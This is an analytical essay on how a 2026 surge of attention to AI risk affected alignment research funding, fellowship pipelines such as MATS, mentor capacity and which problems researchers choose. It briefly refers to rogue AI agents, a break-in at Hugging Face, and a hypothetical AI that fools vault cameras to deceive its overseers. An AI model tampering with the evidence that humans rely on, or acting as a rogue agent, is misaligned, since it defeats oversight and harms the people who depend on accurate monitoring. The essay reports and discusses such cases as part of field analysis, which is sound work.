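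Resolution's founders want 40 to 80 staff within two years. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445* reports that they were approaching 30 within a couple of months. Some of those staff came through a merger in that period with Timaeus, an existing alignment nonprofit, and others came from the British institute's alignment team. Resolution's leader, Geoffrey Irving, was the institute's chief scientist. An institution that grew out of the 2023 surge supplied much of the leadership for the biggest alignment nonprofit of 2026. So far the grant has mainly reorganised people who were already in the field. The founders write that a shortage of experienced researchers limits how much funders can usefully spend, and that their own recruiting may make the shortage worse.

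Other funding began even earlier. FAR.AI secured more than $30 million in commitments during 2025, with Coefficient Giving again among the main supporters (*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, 2026). Redwood Research, one of the groups OpenAI brought in after the break-in at Hugging Face, depends on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, according to Stan's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026).

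Much larger sums may come from the AI companies' own founders and staff. In March 2026, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* estimated that the pledge by Anthropic's seven co-founders to give away 80% of their wealth was worth about $38 billion. That was nearly ten times what Coefficient Giving had given to all causes in its history. By the time Anthropic went public, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* put the pledge at $112 billion. The founders made the pledge before the surge, and its value grew because Anthropic's valuation rose, while the public was turning against AI companies.

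Nobody knows how much of this will go to alignment research. Global health and animal welfare charities are also hoping for a share. Many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their stock until spring 2027. Stan relays Berger's projection that AI wealth will add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, but that figure covers every cause and assumes that both Anthropic and OpenAI go public.

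Companies' own spending on alignment is even harder to estimate because they don't report it separately. OpenAI made the most specific promise in July 2023, during that year's surge, when it pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team for aligning superhuman systems. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024 after Sutskever and Leike left, and Fortune reported that the team had never received the promised share.

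Investors have also put a reported $8 billion into Safe Superintelligence, the company Sutskever founded afterwards (Singh, 2026, *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*). The company aims to advance capabilities as well as safety, so not all of this should be counted as alignment money. These totals also shouldn't be added together, since some are grants, some are pledges of shares and some are investments. Anthropic's operating expenses last year came to more than $12 billion, according to CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding*, so Resolution's whole grant would have covered about five days of them.

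### New money after the summer

Britain is the clearest example of public money following the 2026 surge. On 12 October, AI minister Kanishka Narayan announced measures to strengthen cyber defences and prepare for serious incidents with autonomous AI, as WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) reported. Twelve days later the government set out a package of about £600 million, including an extra £120 million for the AI Security Institute, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

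The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* connects the announcement with the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. It also mentions that two days earlier, governments and companies around the world had shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. The institute might well have received some increase anyway, so the £120 million is an upper limit on what the surge added to its budget.

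Most of the rest of the package funded work other than alignment research. By CNA's breakdown, £165 million was for biosecurity and £130 million for cyber defence, and smaller amounts went to British AI companies, chip design, economic research and regional mayors. The Budget itself added £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit that will investigate incidents involving rogue AI agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). That work is closer to alignment, but establishing what an agent did may not show how to train one that wouldn't do it.

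By October, politicians had come to see AI risk largely as a problem of hacking and biological threats, and funding went to work on those problems, which is consistent with Hilgartner and Bosk's account. Nvidia also promised British researchers $50 million worth of computing a year for five years, much of it for university groups that work on the safety of AI agents and robots (The News, *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety*).

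### Hearings and lawsuits without research budgets

In the United States, politicians and officials responded to the surge mainly by demanding investigation and regulation. According to an observer of the Senate hearing on rogue AI, whose account Mowshowitz relays, every senator present thought the country needed both much harsher liability for AI developers and new legislation, and soon. The alignment researcher Alex Turner sent the committee a statement that called for whistleblower protections, rapid incident reporting, containment from the start of training, and liability. Around the same time, the Federal Trade Commission was investigating Anthropic and OpenAI, California's attorney general served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, and a legal nonprofit sued the company over the break-in.

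None of this funds experiments. This may be partly because people were angry with the companies, and a government angry with a company tends to want penalties. The political system matters too. A British prime minister who wants an institute can usually get the Treasury to fund one within weeks, whereas an American president needs Congress to appropriate the money. After the 2023 surge, Congress allowed up to $10 million for the new American institute, less than a tenth of Britain's initial funding.

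In April 2024, Semafor published an analysis arguing that Congress would do more for safety by funding basic AI research than by passing a comprehensive law about a technology that nobody understood well. It cited a Georgetown University study which found that only 2% of AI research was about safety, even when safety was defined broadly enough to include bias.

The argument is weaker now, because harmful incidents have given legislators more evidence to work from. Laws can also create research jobs indirectly, since a company that has to pay for the damage its models cause has a reason to hire people who can predict how they will behave. But the company would mostly fund the testing and security that the law or its insurers required, and theorists with ten-year plans would probably get little of the money. It is also too early to conclude that the American surge will produce nothing, because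 the Congress elected in November 2026 has not yet written a budget.

### When a budget doubles and then stops

The best-known warning about a rapid increase in research funding comes from American medicine. Congress doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's main funder of biomedical research, from $13.7 billion in 1998 to about $27 billion in 2003. After that, the budget rose slightly in most years, but research costs rose faster, so by 2008 it bought roughly a tenth less than it had in 2003.

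According to the NIH, researchers submitted about 24,000 applications for research project grants in 1998 and about 46,000 in 2006. The share that succeeded fell from about 31% to about 20%. Grants were therefore harder to get three years after the NIH's budget had doubled than before the doubling began.

This can happen even without a budget cut. For example, an agency might support 400 four-year grants at a time, with 100 ending and 100 starting each year. If its budget then grows by 15% a year for five years, which doubles it, the agency can award 160 new grants in the first year and about 265 in the fifth. If the budget stays the same in the sixth year, the agency can award only about 169, a fall of more than a third, because most of its money is already committed to grants from the previous three years.

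Meanwhile, the number of people seeking grants keeps rising, because universities hire and train for the growth they have just seen. In *NIH in the Post-Doubling Era* (2006), Elias Zerhouni, then the NIH's director, wrote that universities had built new laboratories during the boom and filled them with scientists who needed grants, while most of each year's budget was already committed to earlier awards.

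A sudden slowdown in funding hurts the newest researchers most. A student who started a doctorate in 1999, when money was plentiful, would have sought her first grant in about 2006. By then she had spent years on training that was hard to use elsewhere, and she was competing with established scientists who had longer records and could submit several applications. In *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (2009), the economists Richard Freeman and John Van Reenen blamed the slowdown for a career crisis among young researchers and recommended steadier growth and more support for people early in their careers.

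The share of NIH awards that went to researchers aged 35 or under fell from 23% in 1980 to under 4% by the early 2000s, according to the National Research Council's *Bridges to Independence* (2005). The decline began long before the NIH budget started doubling in 1998, so the doubling can't be the only cause, but the extra thirteen billion dollars a year didn't reverse it.

### Whether alignment could go the same way

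Alignment research outside the companies has already suddenly lost funding once. In 2022 the Future Fund, a charity financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, committed about $160 million within a few months, some of it to AI safety. FTX went bankrupt that November, and the fund's staff resigned, warning that the fund probably couldn't honour many of its grants.

The field still depends on a few donors, and the next wave of money depends on the AI industry. Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder for now, and the founders hope to raise at least ten times their initial target if their approach works. Stan argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on those companies' share prices. If AI shares collapsed, donors would have less to give just as the companies had less to spend on their own safety teams. A law that slowed AI development, which many people in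 the field want, might also lower the value of the shares that are expected to pay for their research.

In some ways alignment is less exposed than biomedicine was. Many people retrain for it in months instead of spending most of a decade on a doctorate and further training, so fewer would be partway through training when the money stopped. Donors, unlike Congress, don't have to spend on an annual schedule, and can pay for several years in advance or set up an endowment. Alignment researchers' skills are also in great demand elsewhere.

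That last advantage helps the researcher more than the field. A biologist who couldn't get a grant in 2006 might have had to leave science. An alignment researcher who loses a grant in 2028 can probably get a well-paid job at an AI company, if the industry is still hiring, but may end up making models more capable. Newcomers would be the most likely to leave. Resolution doesn't currently plan to hire anyone who still needs much mentoring, so its $160 million will do little to protect them.

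## How newcomers enter, and what limits their number

Most people become alignment researchers by first working under one. Resolution doesn't plan to take people on at that stage, so newcomers depend on fellowships and on researchers willing to take time from their own work. A surge of attention can, within weeks, triple the number of people looking for a supervisor. Training a newcomer to supervise others takes years, so many of the people a surge attracts may not find a supervisor.

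### From hearing of the problem to a first job

Newcomers usually hear of AI risk, take a short course, join a research fellowship, write a first paper and then look for a job, though some skip steps. There is little good evidence on how they first hear of it. BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit that teaches introductory AI safety courses, tried in 2024 to find out whether paying for advertisements was worthwhile. Jones (2024), in *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*, admits that BlueDot collected poor data and that the advertisements brought in too few people to analyse.

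BlueDot Impact's courses are free and online. It says participants read for two or three hours a week, then discuss the reading for two hours in a group of about eight with a facilitator. A course lasts five weeks, or five days in its intensive form. Some people then go to a bootcamp such as ML4Good, which takes about 20 people for nine days and looks for applicants who have already done something like a BlueDot course.

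Fellowships give newcomers their first experience of research, under a mentor. SPAR is part-time and remote. Pivotal Research brings about 25 fellows to London for nine weeks. MATS, originally short for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, is larger and better known. Its fellows work full-time for 10 to 12 weeks, mostly in Berkeley, and MATS says they should expect at least an hour a week with their mentor. Those who do well can apply for a paid extension of 6 to 12 months, and about 80% of recent applicants got one.

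A fellow's first paper often comes out of the extension. Employers want to see published work, and in the *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, over 60% of fellows still named their publication record as an obstacle at the end of the programme. Someone who first heard of alignment in September 2026 could take a course that autumn, start a fellowship in summer 2027 and finish an extension in 2028, and few people on this route will publish much before then.

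Courses can grow much faster than fellowships because they need less of an expert's time. A facilitator spends ten hours over five weeks with eight people, or an hour and a quarter per person. A MATS mentor spends at least ten hours with a single fellow or a small group, and also needs a research project that a beginner can usefully join.

### Applicants and places

When the organisers of what became BlueDot's alignment course opened its second round in 2021, one of them expected about 50 applications, but 268 arrived. In 2022 the course accepted 342 of 450 applicants. BlueDot Impact counts 400 participants in that year's course, 900 people trained in 2023, when it also taught biosecurity and AI governance, and 3,500 in 2024. By 2026 the total had passed 10,000. These are numbers of people taught, so they partly reflect how much teaching BlueDot, which has raised $71 million, could pay for.

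BlueDot Impact claims that 25% of its graduates find "impactful roles" within six months. If all 10,000 of its participants had graduated, that would be 2,500 people, which is more than any estimate of the whole alignment field. Either most of those roles are outside technical alignment research, or far fewer people finish the courses than start them.

MATS is much harder to get into. MATS's *Summer 2022* lists 31 fellows and seven mentors in the program's first full-scale cohort. The figures for the next two cohorts in the table below come from MATS's own reports, and its *How many applicants made it to each stage?* covers applications for summer 2026. The numbers of fellows and mentors for summer 2025 are less reliable because they come from a machine-written page, Longterm Wiki's *MATS ML Alignment Theory Scholars program*.

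| MATS cohort | Applicants | Accepted | Fellows | Mentors | Fellows per mentor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | 461 | 15% | 60 | 15 | 4.0 |
| Winter 2023–24 | 429 | 15% | 63 | 20 or 23 | 2.7 to 3.2 |
| Summer 2025 | 1,454 | about 7% | 98 | 57 | 1.7 |
| Summer 2026 | 2,203 | 5.7% | 120 | 100 | 1.2 |

Surprisingly, applications to MATS jumped only after the surge in public attention had ended. In spring 2023, as experts' warnings filled the news, MATS advertised more widely than before, including on a YouTube channel about AI safety, but had yet to see a "massive influx" of applicants from these sources. The next cohort attracted slightly fewer applicants. The number then jumped to 1,184 for summer 2024, according to MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*. Later cohorts attracted 878 applicants for the following winter, 1,454 for summer 2025, 1,296 for the winter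 after that and 2,210 for summer 2026 (2,203 after MATS removed duplicates). Part of the 2024 jump may come from a change in the application process or in what MATS counted. But the summer 2026 record also came from a period of low public attention, because MATS had finished selecting that cohort by May.

The applicants also seem to have become better qualified. The share who had a doctorate or were working on one rose from 20% to 28% over the first four of these five cohorts. These figures, from MATS's own table, contradict its description of a slow trend towards fewer formal credentials. The table's percentages for summer 2026 add up to only 75%, so they can't confirm either trend.

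Application counts overstate the number of newcomers. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that about 26% of the summer 2026 applicants had applied to MATS before. Many people also apply to several programmes in the same season. Pivotal Research typically accepts about 3% of applicants, and it says similar programmes accept 1 to 5%. But if the same few thousand people apply everywhere, each has a better chance of getting in somewhere than these rates suggest.

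It is too early to know how many people the surge of 2026 has prompted to apply. No programme appears to have published a count of applicants since Jacob Coxon's resignation. MATS announced that applications for its autumn cohort closed on 7 June, more than a month before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. A separate MATS residency accepted applications from 25 August to 31 October, a period that included the height of the surge. The residency takes at most 30 people a year, and MATS didn't plan to send its first decisions until late November.

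The selection takes a lot of applicants' time. For summer 2026, a language model screened and scored the applications, and 804 people reached the stage where mentors choose. Mentors ranked 189 of them, and 126 received offers. The pseudonymous blogger yeedrag (2025), in *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, recorded spending 22 hours on an unsuccessful application to the previous cohort, including 13 on questions for particular mentors. If the 678 people who reached the last stage for summer 2026 without an offer each spent that long, together they spent about 15,000 hours, or more than seven years of full-time work.

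SPAR accepted around 18% of applicants in the same season. It first rejected yeedrag, apparently through a misunderstanding, and reversed the decision after two mentors asked what had happened.

### How many papers there are

The number of safety papers has grown faster than the number of applicants, but the measured rate depends heavily on the definition of safety. *Whose Safety?*, which covers 69,290 papers from ten conferences, counts 34 safety papers in 2020 (0.5% of all accepted papers), 160 (1.5%) in 2023, 580 (4.0%) in 2024 and 1,282 (6.4%) in 2025.

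The conferences accepted nearly three times as many papers overall in 2025 as in 2020. At the 2020 share, they would have accepted about 99 safety papers in 2025, so most of the increase came from growth in the share of research that deals with safety. The sharpest rise came between 2023 and 2024, when the number of safety papers rose 3.6-fold. The increase the following year was larger in absolute terms, at 702 papers compared with 420, but it started from a larger base.

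Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, searched for keywords in the titles and abstracts of papers from leading AI conferences. They found about 600 safety papers in 2022, or 9% of the total, and over 2,000 in 2025, or about 12%. *Whose Safety?* includes only 126 safety papers from 2021 and 2022 combined.

Most of the gap comes from what each count includes. Chalkidis and Søgaard count work on hate speech, bias and factual errors, which was already common before ChatGPT. *Whose Safety?* puts most such work under ethics or reliability, and reserves "safety" for aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems. This narrower category was almost empty in 2020, so its growth looks much faster.

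The narrow count also depends on a language model, which used titles and abstracts first to pick out candidates and then to classify whether safety or ethics was a main aim of each paper. A second model matched 85% of the classifications of aims, but much of this agreement could be chance, because most candidates passed. A human reviewer checked 34 disagreements and agreed with the original model in 29. The exact totals could easily be wrong, but the counts from the first, looser screening follow the same upward curve.

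An older review, *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025), found far fewer papers. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed work up to November 2023, followed up references from influential papers, and kept 383 papers from all years. The keyword search finds more than that for 2022 alone, even though the review defines safety broadly enough to include coping with noisy data. The review included only papers that gave safe AI as a motivation and offered methods useful beyond one application. Because the collection was meant for close reading, its size is a poor measure of the size of the literature.

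None of these counts measures newcomers directly. They can include an established machine-learning researcher who publishes one safety paper and goes back to other work, and they may leave out a new theorist who posts her results on a forum.

### Public attention or useful language models

ChatGPT set off a surge of public attention and also showed researchers that language models had become good enough to be worth studying. Either could explain the jump in papers between 2023 and 2024. *Whose Safety?* treats the jump as consistent with accounts that date safety's institutional rise to 2023, but the timing alone can't show that public attention caused the jump.

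Research on language models grew enough to explain most of the rise. By Chalkidis and Søgaard's count, papers on generative AI went from about 900 in 2022 (15% of all papers at the conferences they studied) to about 9,000 in 2025 (half of all papers). Their broad count of safety papers little more than tripled. Their narrow count rose eightfold between 2023 and 2025, closer to the growth in generative AI. Researchers who turned to language models for ordinary scientific reasons would have produced many safety papers even if the public had never heard of extinction risk.

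Safety papers more than doubled from 2024 to 2025 even though public attention was low in both years, which also supports this explanation. In 2014 the public was alarmed, but there was no capable language model to experiment on, and most machine-learning researchers ignored the subject. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh found growth from 2016 onwards and suspect that deep learning was partly responsible, though they didn't test this. Of the 2,182 papers in the narrow count, only 28 deal mainly with control, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological risk, the subjects closest to the public warnings.

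The best argument that public attention brings people into the field is that its effects are delayed. A student who became alarmed in spring 2023 might have published her first paper in 2025, and the institutes and grants that followed the 2023 surge funded research long after most people had stopped searching for the subject. Even so, useful language models probably account for most of the growth in papers. Attention might matter more for fellowship applicants, many of whom have not yet done any research. But the number of MATS applicants hardly changed during the 2023 surge, so if attention brought them in, it took a year or more.

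### A model of mentor capacity

A simple calculation can show how mentors limit growth. Suppose that each mentor takes on *k* newcomers a year, that a fraction *p* of those newcomers become mentors two years later, and that a fraction *d* of mentors leave each year. Then:

mentors next year = (1 − *d*) × mentors this year + *p* × *k* × mentors last year

The calculation starts with 100 mentors and *k* = 1.2 because MATS had 100 mentors and 120 fellows in summer 2026. This treats one cohort as a whole year's intake. The other values, *p* = 0.2, *d* = 0.05, and 100 mentors in the year before the start, are assumptions.

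In the first year, 95 of the 100 mentors stay and 24 of the 120 people who trained the year before begin to mentor, for a total of 119. In the second year, 113 of those 119 stay and another 24 join, making 137. The table continues this calculation for five years and compares a constant 2,200 applicants a year, about the number for summer 2026, with three times as many.

| Year | Mentors | Places | Rejected, with 2,200 applicants | Rejected, with 6,600 applicants |
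|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 120 | 94.5% | 98.2% |
| 1 | 119 | 143 | 93.5% | 97.8% |
| 2 | 137 | 164 | 92.5% | 97.5% |
| 3 | 159 | 191 | 91.3% | 97.1% |
| 4 | 184 | 220 | 90.0% | 96.7% |
| 5 | 213 | 255 | 88.4% | 96.1% |

Mentors and places roughly double in five years, whether or not the number of applicants triples. Tripling it only raises the rejection rate, adding 4,400 rejections a year. This follows directly from the equation, which has no term for applicants, so the table isn't evidence about the real world. It shows what happens if there are already more suitable applicants than places and a larger pool doesn't change *k*, *p* or *d*.

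The result depends heavily on *p*, the share of newcomers who become mentors, which nobody seems to have measured. If only one newcomer in ten becomes a mentor, there are 136 mentors after five years instead of 213. If three in ten do, there are 307. Below about one in 24, the number of mentors eventually shrinks, because too few newcomers replace the mentors who leave. At least some newcomers do become mentors. Marius Hobbhahn, for example, was a MATS fellow in the winter of 2022–23, founded Apollo Research and has since mentored fellows himself, according to Longterm Wiki.

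The 5% annual leaving rate may be too low for recent newcomers. MATS reports that 80% of people who finished the program before 2025 now work directly in AI safety or security. At 5% a year, a cohort would take about four years to lose a fifth of its members, and most of these people finished more recently than that. However, some of the other 20% may never have started a safety job, and established mentors may leave less often.

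### Whether mentors are the real limit

The number of MATS mentors has grown much faster than the model predicts, from 15 in summer 2023 to 100 in summer 2026, almost 90% a year. The model assumes that all new mentors are former newcomers, but MATS could also recruit established researchers who had never mentored for it. In winter 2023–24, 16 of its 23 mentors were new to the programme. MATS can't rely on such recruits for long in a field with perhaps 600 technical staff. Once most of the willing researchers are mentoring, growth has to come from newcomers who have become experienced enough to mentor, as in the model.

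The number of fellows only doubled over the same three years, so each mentor now has far fewer of them. At the 2023 ratio of four to one, 100 mentors could take 400 people. Joint supervision may explain some of the difference. In MATS's largest group, dozens of researchers from Anthropic, Redwood, OpenAI and elsewhere propose projects and often supervise them together, so a mentor in 2026 may give less time than one did in 2023. MATS also now runs three fellowships a year instead of two, which would raise *k* if the same people mentor more than once.

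Funding has also limited the number of places. In its report on summer 2023, MATS described itself as "principally bottlenecked on mentor time", but it also lacked the funds to take all the fellows its mentors wanted. It then cut the stipend from $40 to $30 an hour. According to the *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, this paid for about 18 more fellows in a cohort of 63. When mentors can take more fellows, a surge that brings in donations can add places quickly.

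However, 95% of mentors in the same cohort expected that time spent on one more fellow would slow down their own projects. Adding the fellow can still be worthwhile if they become a productive researcher, but the field gets that benefit only after the mentor's work has slowed.

There is no shortage of people who want to mentor. In summer 2023 MATS turned away only about two of those who offered, but for the winter cohort that began in early 2026 it accepted just 27%. Its standard for mentors, its budget or its office space may now limit the number of places, but the acceptance rate doesn't show which. If the limit is the standard, MATS could add places quickly by lowering it, at some risk to the quality of supervision.

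A larger applicant pool could still help if it let mentors choose better people, who would be more likely to become mentors themselves. The evidence for this is weak. MATS (2026) compared four cohorts and found that mentors' average ratings of their fellows stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10. Applicants' answers on their forms explained at most about a quarter of the variation in later ratings, and a programming test that strongly predicted who got in didn't predict how well they did. Mentors may have raised their expectations over time, so the stable ratings don't rule out an improvement. But if the forms are such a weak guide to later ratings, choosing 120 people from 6,600 may not produce a much better cohort than choosing them from 2,200.

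A surge would add more capacity if it attracted experienced researchers from other fields. They would have to learn the subject, but some could supervise others within a year or two, since they already know how to run a research project. At the 2026 ratio, 20 new supervisors would add 24 places a year.

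## Which problems newcomers choose when nobody steers them

A newcomer who wins a fellowship place has about three months to produce something to show a funder or employer. Only some alignment problems yield results that quickly. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, the alignment theorist John Wentworth (2024) argued that how quickly problems yield results largely determines which ones the field works on, and that most of its researchers have ended up on problems that are easy rather than important.

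### Wentworth's argument

The post opens with an old joke about a drunk man who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there. Scientists call this habit of searching where it is easy the streetlight effect. Wentworth thinks most safety researchers choose problems they can make progress on, whether or not humanity's survival is likely to depend on those problems.

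Wentworth doesn't try to prove this, and refers doubtful readers to other posts. In one of them, Soares describes the kind of problem Wentworth has in mind, where a system's abilities may suddenly start to work in all sorts of new situations while its good behaviour does not carry over. Wentworth focuses on how the field came to neglect such problems, and proposes two mechanisms.

One is selection by funders and employers. Wentworth imagines two new researchers, Alice and Bob, who each spend a few months on a problem. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to report what it knows even when the evidence people can see is misleading. She learns why this is hard, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical governance. Bob works on debate, in which two models argue and a person judges between them. He soon has some modest results, so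 he carries on and funders keep paying him. Anyone can see that Bob has produced something, but it is very hard to tell whether his work makes human survival more likely.

A calculation with invented percentages shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose that 100 newcomers divide evenly between hard and easy problems. Each year, 80% of those on easy problems have enough to show to continue, but only 30% of those on hard ones do. After two years, 32 people are still working on easy problems and four or five on hard ones. Almost 90% of the remaining researchers now work on easy problems, although nobody preferred them at the start. The outcome would be the same if the easy problems were also the important ones, and Wentworth accepts that they might be.

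He thinks companies select among ideas in a similar way. A chief executive who wants to win the race to advanced AI consults two respected safety thinkers. One believes alignment is incompatible with racing, while the other's views leave a little room to race. The executive adopts the more convenient view as company policy, perhaps sincerely.

The other mechanism is psychological, which Wentworth calls "flinching away". Carol, like Alice, is studying how to get a model to report what it knows. She notices that a capable system could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. An AI guarding a vault, for instance, could feed the cameras a picture of an untouched vault. Carol wonders whether anyone could solve the problem without trusting the sensors. She sees no way to begin, and within seconds she turns back to something easier.

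After choosing the easier problem, she may justify it to herself as a useful step, or tell herself that future AI systems will solve the rest. Wentworth thinks that most often she never asks whether solving it would help with the harder problem, because the people around her treat her work as useful.

If selection is the main cause, funders could help by supporting people for longer and asking for fewer early results. But if the main cause is flinching, a longer grant would only give Carol more time to work on the easier problem.

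### The case for recruiting physicists

Wentworth's main remedy is to recruit different people. He says the effective altruism movement's student clubs are to blame, because they supplied the field with fairly typical science and engineering undergraduates, who look at the hardest problems and see nowhere to start. He says physicists often do see somewhere to start, and he puts the necessary level at roughly that of a physics postdoc.

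He cares about the skills rather than the degree, and has only an undergraduate degree himself. In the comments he explained that physicists know a lot of applied mathematics, so they can recognize when a new problem resembles a familiar one and use the same tools. He doubts that training can replace years of technical study. He would also like the recruits to form a community mostly separate from the existing field, which might otherwise draw them towards easier work.

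His account of recruitment doesn't fit MATS. According to programme figures given in a reply, only about 20% of fellows in the previous four or so cohorts were undergraduates, and about half of those accepted were working professionals. Student groups ranked sixth among the main sources of applicants, behind sources such as personal recommendations and posts on X. Some of the professionals may have joined a student group years earlier, so the ranking could understate how much these groups matter.

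There is also little evidence that physicists do better. Wentworth relies on his impression of the people at ILIAD, a conference on alignment theory. One commenter asked whether anything had come of the conference half a year later, which would be a better test than whether the participants seemed to know where to start.

Another reply came from a physics doctoral student who feared extinction from AI and wanted to know how to help. One person advised the student to avoid the existing field's influence and think the problem through from scratch. Others recommended MATS, but the first adviser objected that it would push the student towards problems that are easy to work on rather than important. A physicist with the right skills would still need funding to think independently and a way to tell whether the thinking was going well.

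### Whether easy problems are the wrong ones

Most of Wentworth's critics accept that researchers prefer problems they can make progress on, and many think this is often sensible. In a later review of Wentworth's post, one critic wrote that much of the supposed streetlight work was correct prioritisation by tractability, meaning how much progress extra effort is likely to produce. Spending a year on an extremely important problem can still be a poor use of time if nobody can do anything about it.

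Easier work may also produce tools for harder problems. One commenter compared Wentworth's complaint to an old one about neural networks, that they only imitated language and made no progress on real understanding. Many academics disliked GPT-2, and hardly anyone noticed the first paper on how language models improve with scale, yet both turned out to be important steps. The commenter thought interpretability might turn out to be one too. Wentworth largely agreed, and said that if the field had about ten times as long as it seems to have, interpretability would plausibly be on track to handle the core problems.

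A weakness of the analogy is that people remember GPT-2 because it led to bigger things, and have forgotten most of the modest projects that didn't. But Wentworth's concession still matters, because interpretability is the most common subject in published safety research.

It is also uncertain which problems are the hard ones. A critic pointed out that the lists of core problems Wentworth links to all differ, and that the theorist Paul Christiano published 27 disagreements with Yudkowsky's list. If most people are wrong about what makes alignment difficult, a persistent researcher may spend years on a problem that doesn't matter. The same critic guessed that persistence with unpromising ideas has held the field back as much as the streetlight effect has.

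Experiments can expose such mistakes, and some commenters thought the field should have turned to them sooner. Early theorists sometimes assumed that an AI system had unlimited computing power or a sharp boundary between itself and the world, and they had no real system to test their conclusions on. Defenders of theory answer that scientists in every mathematical field use such simplifications. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that almost all progress in deep learning has come from experiment, often through crude tricks, and predicts that alignment will advance the same way.

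This argument is persuasive for failures people can see. Deep learning could advance by trial and error because a bad trick gave a bad score. In Carol's example, the system controls the evidence, so a bad method could get an excellent score. The disagreement therefore depends heavily on whether dangerous systems will fail visibly and on a small scale before they fail disastrously. The break-in at Hugging Face was a visible failure, which somewhat supports the experimentalists, but nobody knows how many failures went unnoticed.

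A more modest argument for theory survives most of these objections. One supporter of theoretical work accepted that experiments on current models are valuable, but argued that an additional researcher would contribute more by working on theory because it is so neglected. Someone can accept this without believing that most alignment researchers are wasting their time. The argument depends on how the field divides its work, which is easier to check than whether the work will save lives.

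### How to tell selection from flinching

If selection by funders and employers mostly explains which problems people work on, newcomers' first projects should be fairly varied, and the range should narrow as people on hard problems leave. If newcomers themselves avoid hard problems, most of their first projects should already be easy. A fellowship could test this by comparing its fellows' first projects with their work three years later and with who received further funding. No published study seems to have done this.

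Even that comparison would be complicated, because many newcomers don't choose their first problem freely. A mentor proposes it, and a sensible mentor proposes something a beginner can finish in 12 weeks. The first project could then look easy even if the newcomer wanted to try something harder.

So far, the evidence is mostly anecdotes from people who chose to comment on Wentworth's post. One doubted that researchers flinch at all, because pointing out a new difficulty wins respect. Another replied that five years earlier people had said fairly openly that the real problems were too hard and that they needed to eat. A third, who had met between 100 and 200 safety people in two years, thought the vast majority were doing comfortable, tractable work. A fourth had repeatedly spent months on the hard problems, alone and without funding, and had burned out each time. That story is close to Alice's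 and did not involve flinching.

Resolution's grant, much of it for mathematical theory, shows that at least one funder will pay for work that may not produce quick results. But the grant went to established researchers, so it doesn't show that funders would be as patient with newcomers like those in Wentworth's example, who had no track record.

### What published safety papers are about

The best recent data on which problems researchers choose come from *Whose Safety?*, which also sorted its 2,182 safety papers by main topic. About 85% of them appeared in 2024 or 2025, so the totals mostly describe the field after its rapid growth. In the table, red-teaming means attacking a model to find out how it can go wrong, and alignment training means training it to behave as its developers want.

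| Main topic | Papers, 2020–25 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 761 | 34.9% |
| Red-teaming | 422 | 19.3% |
| Alignment training | 398 | 18.2% |
| Robustness to deliberate attacks | 127 | 5.8% |
| Safeguards | 124 | 5.7% |
| Oversight of highly capable systems | 113 | 5.2% |
| Evaluations of harm and trustworthiness | 91 | 4.2% |
| Agent foundations | 37 | 1.7% |
| All other topics | 109 | 5.0% |

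The yearly shares imply that the number of agent foundations papers at these conferences went from six in 2020 to about eight in 2025, while the number of interpretability papers went from 19 to about 417. The share of agent foundations fell because the field grew almost entirely in other areas, so the decline is weaker support for Wentworth than it looks. Wentworth would still expect this pattern if newcomers either avoided theory or tried it and left, but the counts can't show which happened.

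The methods show the same pattern. Almost 94% of the safety papers use automated metrics, which a program can compute without human judgment. Only 1.1% study people, 0.8% draw on systems in actual use, and 0.4% audit a system. A researcher with a downloaded model and some computing power can get an automated score in an afternoon, whereas a study of people takes recruitment, permission and money.

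Other parts of the data fit his argument less well. The largest topic is interpretability, which he mostly exempts from his criticism. His example of work with quick rewards is debate, which is a kind of oversight research, and there were only 113 papers on all of oversight in six years. If newcomers simply chose work with quick rewards, there should be more.

The categories also don't separate easy problems from hard ones, because they sort papers by topic and a topic can contain both. One interpretability paper may describe a minor pattern in a small model, and another may try to detect whether a model is concealing something. Each paper also counts under a single main topic. Two language models agreed on the broader topic group for 85% of the papers they both classified, which is good but doesn't show that the groups are the right ones.

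The count also depends on which conferences were chosen, and it omits workshops, journals, preprints and company reports. Theorists often publish on forums, and companies publish much of their work on dangerous behaviour themselves, so the true shares of theory and dangerous-behaviour research are probably higher. Paper counts are still useful for showing where academic careers are growing, but they are a poor guide to alignment research as a whole.

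The names of the groups can mislead as well. The study's "Capability Control & Unlearning" group consists entirely of the 398 papers on alignment training. So part of the growth in work that "constrains" models comes from work that also makes chatbots follow instructions better. Some of this work may reduce danger, but companies had a good reason to want it anyway.

### Work that also improves products

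A difficult problem can still attract many researchers if solving it makes models more commercially valuable. One machine-learning professor who had worked on alignment before it became popular recalls that few AI researchers took it up out of curiosity or fear. From about 2020, language models such as GPT-3 could do far more than most users could get out of them, and researchers needed ways to make the models do what people asked. At first, professors told students who wanted to work on alignment that it was a waste of time. Within a few years, most of the field accepted it as a central technical problem, though they usually denied that it had anything to do with extinction.

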